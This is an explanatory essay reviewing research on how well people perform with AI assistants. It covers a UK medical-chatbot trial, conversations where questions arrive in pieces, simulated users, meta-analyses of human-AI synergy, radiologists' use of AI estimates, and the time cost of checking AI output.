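A multiple-choice exam question lists the possible answers and contains every fact that matters. Someone who feels ill and asks a chatbot for help has neither a list of answers to choose from nor all the relevant facts laid out for them. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

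*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial described here of people using LLMs for medical help, with 1,298 participants in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a student who develops a terrible headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the right response, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

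The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants chose a service and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and counted a list of conditions as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

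They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the transcripts to see how often a relevant condition came up in conversation:

| Model | Right service, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In their final answers, people using these models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. This was significantly worse than the control group, although the trial's summary describes it as no better. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%, or roughly 1.4 times the chatbot users' rate. The control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions.

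The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The potential gain from the models was smaller here. They averaged 56.3% on their own, so users who submitted the model's recommendation every time would have gained only about 13 points.

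Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions. Across the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to their users' scores. In several pairings, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

### Where the right diagnosis went missing

Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In the transcripts of their conversations with users, they did so in about 69%, a drop of 26 percentage points due to elicitation. The figure fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

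Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely to see where elicitation failed. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. In a conversation about gallstones quoted in the paper, the user left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Two other users described a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the user who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about that, and the chatbot could have too.

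The model caused some of the failures. In two conversations, it started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single irrelevant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". It also recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

Users then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Part of the 34-point fall comes from the scoring, though. A list counted as correct if it contained one match, which favours longer lists, and users' lists were shorter. A passing mention among several suggestions is also weaker advice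 than the "right answer" in the accounting formula.

By a rough calculation, users lost more by dropping relevant conditions the models had mentioned than by describing their symptoms poorly. When a relevant condition came up in a conversation, the user went on to name one at most about half the time. If users had described their symptoms well enough for the models to do as well as they do alone, but had still dropped the same share, about 48% would have named a relevant condition, about the same as the control group. If instead they had kept every relevant condition the models did mention, the figure would have been 69%. In ChatBench, by contrast, most failures were in elicitation. This may be because exam users had four fixed options to compare with the reply, while patients had an open list and no way to check it.

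The published figures aren't enough to solve the full formula for both u and v, but the formula shows a problem with the baseline. Suppose that users who reject the model's advice do as well as the control group, so that h is about 0.48. To end up at 34.5% or less, users would have to accept right suggestions less than 5% of the time and wrong ones almost always, which is hard to believe. More likely, h was much lower for people with a chatbot. Bean and colleagues report that the control group relied far more on search engines. Chatbot users had mostly given up searching, so they had less information when they used their own judgment. In that case, uplift was negative because the chatbot replaced a source that served people better, which doesn't mean that people did worse with it than they would have with no help at all.

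### Questions that arrive in pieces

Even when users eventually supply every fact, the order can matter. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split questions from existing benchmarks into pieces and had a second language model pass them to the model under test, at most one per message. One question asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the fact about melting comes last, a model that answers as soon as it has the other two numbers will give three hours. When it then receives the melting rate, it should start again and arrive at five hours.

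Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, including writing code and querying databases. The models averaged 90% when they received the whole question at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Accuracy dropped even in conversations with only two messages from the user. The best attempts at each question were only slightly worse when it arrived in pieces, but the gap between the best and worst attempts widened a lot. The researchers attribute these results to models that answer too early, assume missing facts and then rely on their own earlier answers.

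The user in these conversations was a program that always revealed everything in the end. Real users often don't, so Laban and colleagues think the true loss is probably larger. But *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the program was unrealistically passive because it didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. Real people sometimes do. One participant in the Oxford trial steered Llama 3 away from a misreading of kidney-stone symptoms and reached the right conclusion. Both points seem right, and since the first implies that the 25-point drop is too small and the second that it is too large, the drop is better evidence of a weakness in the models than of how much users lose.

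Developers can fix at least some of that weakness. The *Intent Mismatch* experiments added a component that rewrites what the user has said into a clear request before the model sees it, and this recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained small models to answer a question that arrives in pieces as they would answer the whole question, after which they reached 92–100% of their single-message accuracy. Neither method can recover a symptom that the patient never mentions, so the model has to ask about it.

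### What users notice in the reply

Laypeople often can't tell a good reply from a poor one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly higher than others, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. If anything, laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten lay raters are too few for precise estimates, but the result fits the Oxford users' near-random choice among suggestions.

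Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, found the same when people could test the advice by following it. Sixteen participants worked on tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with two assistants based on GPT-4. One was a plain chatbot, and the other could consult the software's manual and suggested better wording for each question. The second assistant's answers were more accurate and relevant, but participants didn't notice the difference. They often followed wrong instructions exactly, had trouble matching the instructions to what was on the screen, and left many tasks unfinished with either assistant.

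The layout of a reply can also hide the important part. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a chatbot replying to someone who feels dizzy. The right next step is to ask the person for more information, but the chatbot does this only at the very end, after a good deal of relevant medical content. An examiner marking the reply for correct content would find the request, but a dizzy patient might stop reading before reaching it.

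Users who know the subject can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model gave the correct diagnosis, and nobody in the control group did. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether a suggested disease fits, the two things the Oxford participants found hard. The cases were also difficult enough to leave a lot of room for improvement.

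Medical training doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small pilot trial in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies. Teams with a language model were neither faster nor more accurate. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. The observers suspected that the students wrote poor prompts and deferred too much to the model, but they didn't measure prompt quality.

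### The models have changed since

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. ChatBench used models of the same generation as the Oxford trial. Developers have since replaced all of them with much stronger ones, and nobody appears to have repeated either trial with a 2026 model.

More medical knowledge alone would change little in the Oxford results, because the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. A newer model could help by asking for the missing symptoms, or by making one clear recommendation instead of listing several possibilities. It is an open question whether current models do this well enough. Chen and colleagues reported in May 2026 that even frontier models lose accuracy when they receive a question in pieces. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks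 but are unsure whether users would benefit. A repeat of the trial would also have a different baseline, because AI-written summaries were still uncommon in search results when the Oxford team ran the original.

### Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

A trial with human users can take more than a year, while models change within months, so researchers may use a language model to simulate the user. The simulator receives a description of a person and a problem, chats with the model under test and gives a final answer. Thousands of these conversations can run overnight, but the simulator is useful only if it fails in the same places as people do.

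In the Oxford study, simulated patients were a poor substitute for real participants. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, told to use everyday language and to have no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, compared with at most 34.5% for people. They also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. Across scenarios, the simulated and human scores had no visible relationship for naming conditions and a weak one for choosing a service, where a ten-point rise in the simulated score went with a rise of only two or three points in the human score. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and could hide a moderate relationship. The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right service or none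 did.

Chang and colleagues had more success after training their simulator on real users. At first, GPT-4o playing the user made too few mistakes. Its results had a correlation of about 0.4 with those of real users, lower than the correlation for the free-text score, which involves no user. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the human conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The correlation rose by 0.22 to 0.63 for people using GPT-4o, and by 0.26 to 0.65 for people using Llama.

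This is an improvement, but for Llama the much simpler free-text test already had a correlation of 0.61, so the simulator added almost nothing. The simulator was also trained on conversations with the same two models it was tested on. The experiment shows that it works on new questions, but nobody has shown that it works on a new model, which is where an evaluator would mostly want to use it.

Studies from 2026 compare simulators with people on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests about flights and shop orders while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing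 77.8% of tasks with the most favourable one.

Differences between the transcripts may explain this. Very short messages made up 29% of those written by people but 1% of those written by GPT-4o in the same role. GPT-4o was also polite about three times as often, and its simulated customers rarely got angry when the agent made a mistake. They tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while real customers said something like "I need help with a return". Tests that use this kind of simulator therefore leave out much of the problem of eliciting information from users.

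Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating users. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour and its opinions of the agent matched those of real users. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small test on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini about the known differences between simulators and real users made it more human in some ways and less so in others, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

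Simulated users can closely match an agent's average success rate with real users but be wrong about its success at particular levels of difficulty. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks so that an agent's success with simulated customers averaged 50%. With real customers in the United States it averaged 45.2%, but the typical error at each level of difficulty was 15 points. The agent did much better with people than with the simulator on the hardest tasks and much worse on some moderate ones. Some of this error comes from how they chose the tasks, because they graded each task's difficulty by five simulated runs, and the agent may have failed all five by chance.

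Their other results don't depend on that choice. Across the full set of shopping tasks, changing only the simulator moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The agent also succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator was less accurate for the second group, with a typical error of 20 points instead of 12. An evaluator who relied on the simulator would not have learned that the agent served some customers worse.

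Real users can also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the τ-bench customer stops only when it has achieved its goal, so it can't lose patience or decide that the purchase isn't worth the trouble. Researchers are developing more realistic simulators that are also cheap. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, a small model trained to imitate users, which produces 100 usable conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general-purpose model. But real conversations scored 28 points higher for naturalness than those of UserLM-2.0, the best simulator in the comparison.

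For now, even people who build tools that simulate human participants recommend them mainly for preparation. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) present software that turns a published study into a program and runs it on simulated participants. They suggest using it to find faults in a procedure before recruiting anyone, and say that it can't replace human evidence for claims about people. Zhou and colleagues would go a little further, using simulators to compare many agents, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order.

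## Why a better adviser need not make a better team

A model with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily help people more, though that is the natural guess without a trial or a realistic simulator. In ChatBench, most of GPT-4o's lead over Llama disappeared once people were using the two models, partly because of poorly worded questions. But a more accurate model can help less even when users see exactly the answer it would give on its own, because the benefit depends on which cases the model gets wrong.

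### Two models and ten cases

Suppose a doctor has ten patients and would diagnose the first six correctly unaided. The doctor is sure about those six and ignores any advice that contradicts those diagnoses. The doctor has no idea about the last four and follows the model. Model A gets seven of the ten right on its own, and model B gets eight.

| | Cases 1–3 | Cases 4–6 | Cases 7–8 | Cases 9–10 | Total right |
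|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | right | right | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| Model A alone | wrong | right | right | right | 7 |
| Model B alone | right | right | right | wrong | 8 |
| Doctor with A | right | right | right | right | 10 |
| Doctor with B | right | right | right | wrong | 8 |

Model A's three mistakes do no harm because the doctor knows those cases and overrules it. Model B makes only two mistakes, but they are on cases that the doctor also gets wrong and can't check. Model A therefore adds four right diagnoses and Model B adds only two, even though Model B is more accurate. The accounting formula for assisted performance can't show this difference, because it has no term for whether the person and the model tend to get the same cases wrong.

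This result also depends on how the doctor treats advice. A doctor who followed every recommendation would match the model, getting seven cases right with A and eight with B, so the better model would make the better team. A doctor who took the advice on only half of the four hard cases would average eight right with A and seven with B, one fewer than B alone.

### What hundreds of experiments found

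Experiments on people working with AI measure success in different units, such as accuracy, grades or minutes. To pool the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis, researchers convert them to a common scale, such as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. (A small correction is applied because small samples exaggerate this ratio.) If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 also means that the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

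*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, AI gave people substantial uplift, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But there was no synergy, because people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

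The average for synergy combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study in the review used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone.

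In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, as the doctor in the ten-case example is on the first six cases. This is plausible, but the review compares different experiments, so it can't establish the cause. Measured synergy is also likely to be slightly low because of chance. If the two partners are about equally good, the one with the higher measured score has probably been a bit lucky, so the combination is compared with a score that is slightly too high.

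Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It was negative when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and isn't significantly different from zero, though it is significantly higher than the first. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to synergy.

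The researchers point out several limits. They had to leave out tasks that neither the human nor the AI can do alone, where combining them might be most valuable. The tasks chosen for experiments may not resemble ordinary work. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular product will perform. Most of the AI systems were older classifiers, which pick from a list of labels and can't hold a conversation.

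*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, addresses this last limit with a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself. AI agents search for new papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and the result was much the same as before. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

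The second figure is far less certain than the first. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included an AI-alone score. Leaving out eight unusual experiments moves the estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. The uplift figure has a different weakness. Gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers publish small studies mainly if they succeed.

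Both uplift and synergy were higher when people and the AI did different parts of the task instead of both answering the whole question. This would make sense if each did the parts they were better at. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the result for synergy (p = 0.031) could easily be due to chance. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to settle whether doing so helps. Uplift was also larger in this review when the AI gave explanations, which had made no difference in the 2024 one.

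The automation is another source of error. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent from a different developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked. The researchers want larger, independent audits. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of its evidence is bound to concern models that developers have since replaced.

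### Counting the same evidence twice

Meta-analyses show that people often fail to make good use of good advice, but they don't show how this happens. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) investigated this by testing 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. The experimenters varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses, so accuracy here means agreement with experts rather than with proven disease.

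The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not significantly improve their average performance. Clinical history, which the AI never had, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. Seeing its estimates made them more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

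Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which can't do any harm on its own, since someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still benefits. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises the estimate to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, which multiplies the odds by six. The AI also gives 40%, based on the same shadow. If the AI's estimate were independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds by six again, reaching 4 to 1, or 80%. But the AI has added nothing new, so the right answer is still 40%.

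In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26. These weights multiply the logarithms of the odds, and both should be 1 when the two opinions are independent. With the radiologists' weights, the radiologist in the example ends up at about 53%. Underweighting the AI limits the error from double counting, but it also loses much of the benefit when the AI provides information the radiologist lacks.

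*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) turns the second mistake into a general model. Each question has two possible answers and a number of clues. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. Each adds up their clues into a score, H for the person and A for the AI. A score is positive for one answer and negative for the other, and it is further from zero when the evidence is stronger.

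A person who neglects the overlap chooses by the sign of H + βA, where β is trust in the AI and ranges from 0 (the AI's score is ignored) to 1 (it counts in full). Any misleading clue they share then pulls the answer the wrong way twice. New clues from the AI compensate for this, but a weak AI has few of them. Kong and colleagues show that a weak AI makes the person less accurate whenever the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2, which is one half at full trust.

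The table applies their formula to someone who trusts the AI fully and is right 76.0% of the time alone.

| AI alone | Person with AI, overlap 0.9 | Person with AI, overlap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| 65% | 75.1% | 78.4% |
| 74% | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| 76% | 76.6% | 83.0% |

With an overlap of 0.9, replacing the 59% AI with the 65% one lowers the team's accuracy, because the better AI gives the person more evidence they already have, which they count twice. The team still ends up less than one point below the person working alone. Overlap does more harm by reducing how much an AI can help. An AI exactly as good as the person raises accuracy by seven points when most of its clues are new to the person, but by less than one point when the person already has most of them.

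If the AI keeps improving, it eventually does better alone than with the person. In this example, that happens at about 77% AI accuracy when the overlap is 0.9 and at about 96% when it is 0.1. Kong and colleagues call it the automation region when the AI alone does best, the impairment region when the person alone does best, and the complementarity region when the team does best.

They then fitted the model to answers from 315 ChatBench participants who had tried each question alone first. GPT-4o fell in the automation region, with 88.4% accuracy alone and 85.1% with people. Llama was on the boundary between automation and complementarity, with 78.7% alone and 79.5% with people, a difference that could be chance. Neither model was near the impairment region. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and the data ruled out the possibility that participants ignored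 it completely. Participants gave the AI just over a quarter of the weight it deserved. With so little trust, a weak AI would do harm only if the overlap were above 0.86, even for a person who ignored the overlap completely.

ChatBench therefore supports the part of the model about trust much more than the part about double counting. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, was more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real users, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than real users, who could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

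The trust estimate is probably too low, though. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got a question right in tests without a user. Some participants worded the question badly and got a worse answer than the model typically gave in those tests. If they sensibly rejected it, the analysis would still count this as too little trust.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, asked how well a team could do with the best possible rule for combining two partners' answers and confidence levels into a single answer. According to their theorem, no such rule can beat the better partner once the partners' errors are correlated beyond a certain threshold, because most disagreements then occur on cases where both are close to guessing. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of people and image-recognition models. Pairs below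 the threshold gained 4.2% over the better partner, while those above it gained 0.3%, which was not significantly different from zero.

If the theorem of Guo and colleagues is read as a strict impossibility, it is hard to reconcile with the model of Kong and colleagues, in which a perfectly rational person gains at least a little from any AI unless it already has all of the person's evidence. The measured pattern is more useful than the theorem, because in both models the gain shrinks as the overlap between the person and the AI grows. Guo and colleagues' simple formula for the threshold applies only when both partners are barely better than chance, so it can't locate the threshold for a strong model. Their result also doesn't cover conversation, in which a person and a chatbot may reach an answer that neither would have given alone.

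### People choose what to ask

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the cases, but in ordinary use people decide which questions to give a model based on what they think it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how these choices can make a more capable model less accurate in practice.

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon learns to give it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus will assume it can do the simpler kind too. If there are 100 questions of each of the three kinds, the first model receives 100 and gets them all right, while the second receives 300 and gets 200 right. The second model's accuracy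 in use is 67%, although it can answer everything the first can. Whether its user is worse off depends on whether the 100 extra right answers outweigh the 100 mistakes.

To study how people generalize from one answer to another, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not revise it. When they raised it, they could be badly wrong. Llama-2, one of the models, correctly tracked which positions three players held during a soccer match, then failed on an almost identical question.

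The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. For a user willing to rely on any model that is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best match, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who insists on 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the worst match, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca had the best, at 0.392. This is weak evidence that stronger models mislead cautious users more, because the gap is very small and the expectations were predictions based on seeing a single answer. People who use a model every day have many more answers to learn from.

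If people rely on a model only where they expect it to succeed, its accuracy elsewhere matters less. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). Their imagined user sees a recommendation with a confidence level and either accepts it or solves the case alone. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and solving the case without help subtracts half a point for effort. A user who always solves cases correctly should then accept any recommendation with at least 75% confidence and solve the rest. The AI's accuracy below 75% confidence doesn't affect this user's score, so developers could give up accuracy there in exchange for more recommendations that are both confident and correct.

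This worked on data that the researchers had made up to illustrate the point. The AI's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, but the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.65. On four real datasets, covering loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the payoff actually achieved fell with both types of AI they trained. A more exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data found better models for two of the four, but the gains were below 0.01. Bansal and colleagues are right that the most accurate AI isn't necessarily the best teammate, but their experiments, which involved no real users, don't show that developers can gain much from training a less accurate one.

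### When the AI does better alone

A lack of synergy is not always a concern, because people can still do much better with the AI than without it. In the hotel-review task, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone but 14 points better than people working unaided. The bird task had plenty of synergy but an uplift of only nine points. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern across experiments, with larger uplift (g = 0.74) when the AI alone outperformed the human alone. Uplift is the relevant measure for someone who has to make the decision personally, or for an evaluator who wants to know what a novice could do with a model.

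An organisation that can choose who decides should care about synergy, and where synergy is negative, the best remedy may be to stop combining people and AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that asking people to review a stronger system's work without giving them a clear role makes the results worse and gives false assurance. They cite a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. They would let the AI handle such tasks openly and have people define the work, deal with exceptions and take responsibility for the outcome.

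Agarwal and colleagues applied this to one abnormality on chest X-rays. They used the AI's estimate to send each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI, and weighed the cost of errors against about $10 of a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would work with the AI much more often, so training might change the answer. The researchers caution that the conclusion may not apply to generative AI. Their system gave only a probability, whereas a chatbot's user can ask for the reasons behind an answer.

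An AI that decides alone also needs someone or something to give it the facts. An X-ray arrives complete, but patients often leave out facts when they describe their symptoms, as the Oxford trial showed. Letting the AI make the final decision would not recover the diagnoses missed because of those omissions, although an AI agent that collected the missing facts itself might.

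## The time it takes to read, check and correct

Most of the experiments so far scored people on whether their answers were right. But people often use AI to save time on work they could do themselves. A benchmark score counts correct outputs but not the time users spend writing the request, waiting for the output, reading it, checking it and fixing it. A model can therefore usually be right and still slow people down.

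### A break-even rule

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With AI, the user spends k minutes on every output, which covers asking, waiting, reading and checking. With probability p the output is usable and the user is done. Otherwise the user has to do the task by hand after all, and the bad output costs a further x minutes, for example to undo the changes it made. The average time with AI is then k + (1 − p)(H + x), so the AI saves time only if

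p·H > k + (1 − p)·x

The left side is the time saved on usable outputs. The right side is the checking time on all outputs plus the extra repair time on bad ones. (If a bad draft is still a useful start, x is negative.) Here are some invented numbers:

| Invented case | H | p | k | x | Minutes saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.60 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Better model | 10 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
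| Perfect model | 10 | 1.00 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Output that is quicker to check | 10 | 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Better model, faster worker | 5 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

At the starting point, the model is right more often than not but saves no time. The better model saves three minutes for someone who would need ten without it, but adds a minute for someone who would need five. Even a perfect model can't save more than six minutes if the user checks everything. Users who skip the checks pass on the model's mistakes.

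*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the same reasoning to *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks. Experts take an average of 404 minutes per task, and a grader takes 109 minutes to assess the result. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time. Suppose an expert reviews every draft, keeps 39% of them and redoes the rest from scratch. The average time per task is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speedup of only 1.12 times over working by hand. If rejected drafts took no time to fix, the average would be 113.5 minutes, a speedup of 3.56 times. The hundredfold speedup in the benchmark's announcement counted only the model's time.

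The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because a draft can be good enough to use without being better than the expert's. *GDPval* also points out that its calculation ignores the time spent reviewing human work, which a supervisor would often check too. But even with instant, flawless drafts, experts who review everything can't exceed the upper figure, a speedup of about 3.7 times, unless they find a faster way to review.

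### Typing aids and dictation

Phone keyboards that suggest the next word show the same trade-off on a small scale. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, asked people to copy text with a keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when a suggestion was likely enough to be right. When suggestions appeared more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard better, but on average they took longer because they had to look at, judge and act on each suggestion.

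*The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* reports an online experiment with 170 people in which using word prediction saved an average of 3.43 characters per phrase but took about two seconds longer than typing the word. People typing on a phone already have to look back and forth between the keyboard and their text, as *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026) explains, and a list of suggestions gives them a third place to look.

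In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) found that suggestions sped up people who were writing captions, though fast typists gained less. The break-even rule predicts this, since a fast typist has a low H and saves little by accepting a word. The suggestions also made captions shorter, with fewer words that the system hadn't predicted, so measuring speed alone would have missed part of the effect.

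Dictation software had a bigger problem, because its mistakes took much longer to fix. *Speech Error Correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003) summarises a 1999 study by Karat and colleagues in which people copied text with a keyboard or with one of three commercial dictation programs. Including the time for corrections, they managed 32.5 words a minute with the keyboard and 13.6 with dictation. Some participants used dictation for several weeks and still reached only 25.1. About a third of their corrections repaired damage from an earlier attempt at correction. For example, the software might type a spoken command into the text, creating a second error.

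In Larson and Mowatt's experiment, 12 people who had never used the software dictated paragraphs of about 90 words from an old western. They spoke at 102 words a minute, not far below the 140 that some in the industry advertised. Including the time spent correcting errors, the rate was 10 words a minute. The experimenters had chosen a poor microphone to produce more errors, and one of the four correction methods, voice commands, was extremely slow. But even with the fastest method, an on-screen keyboard, the rate was about 17 words a minute.

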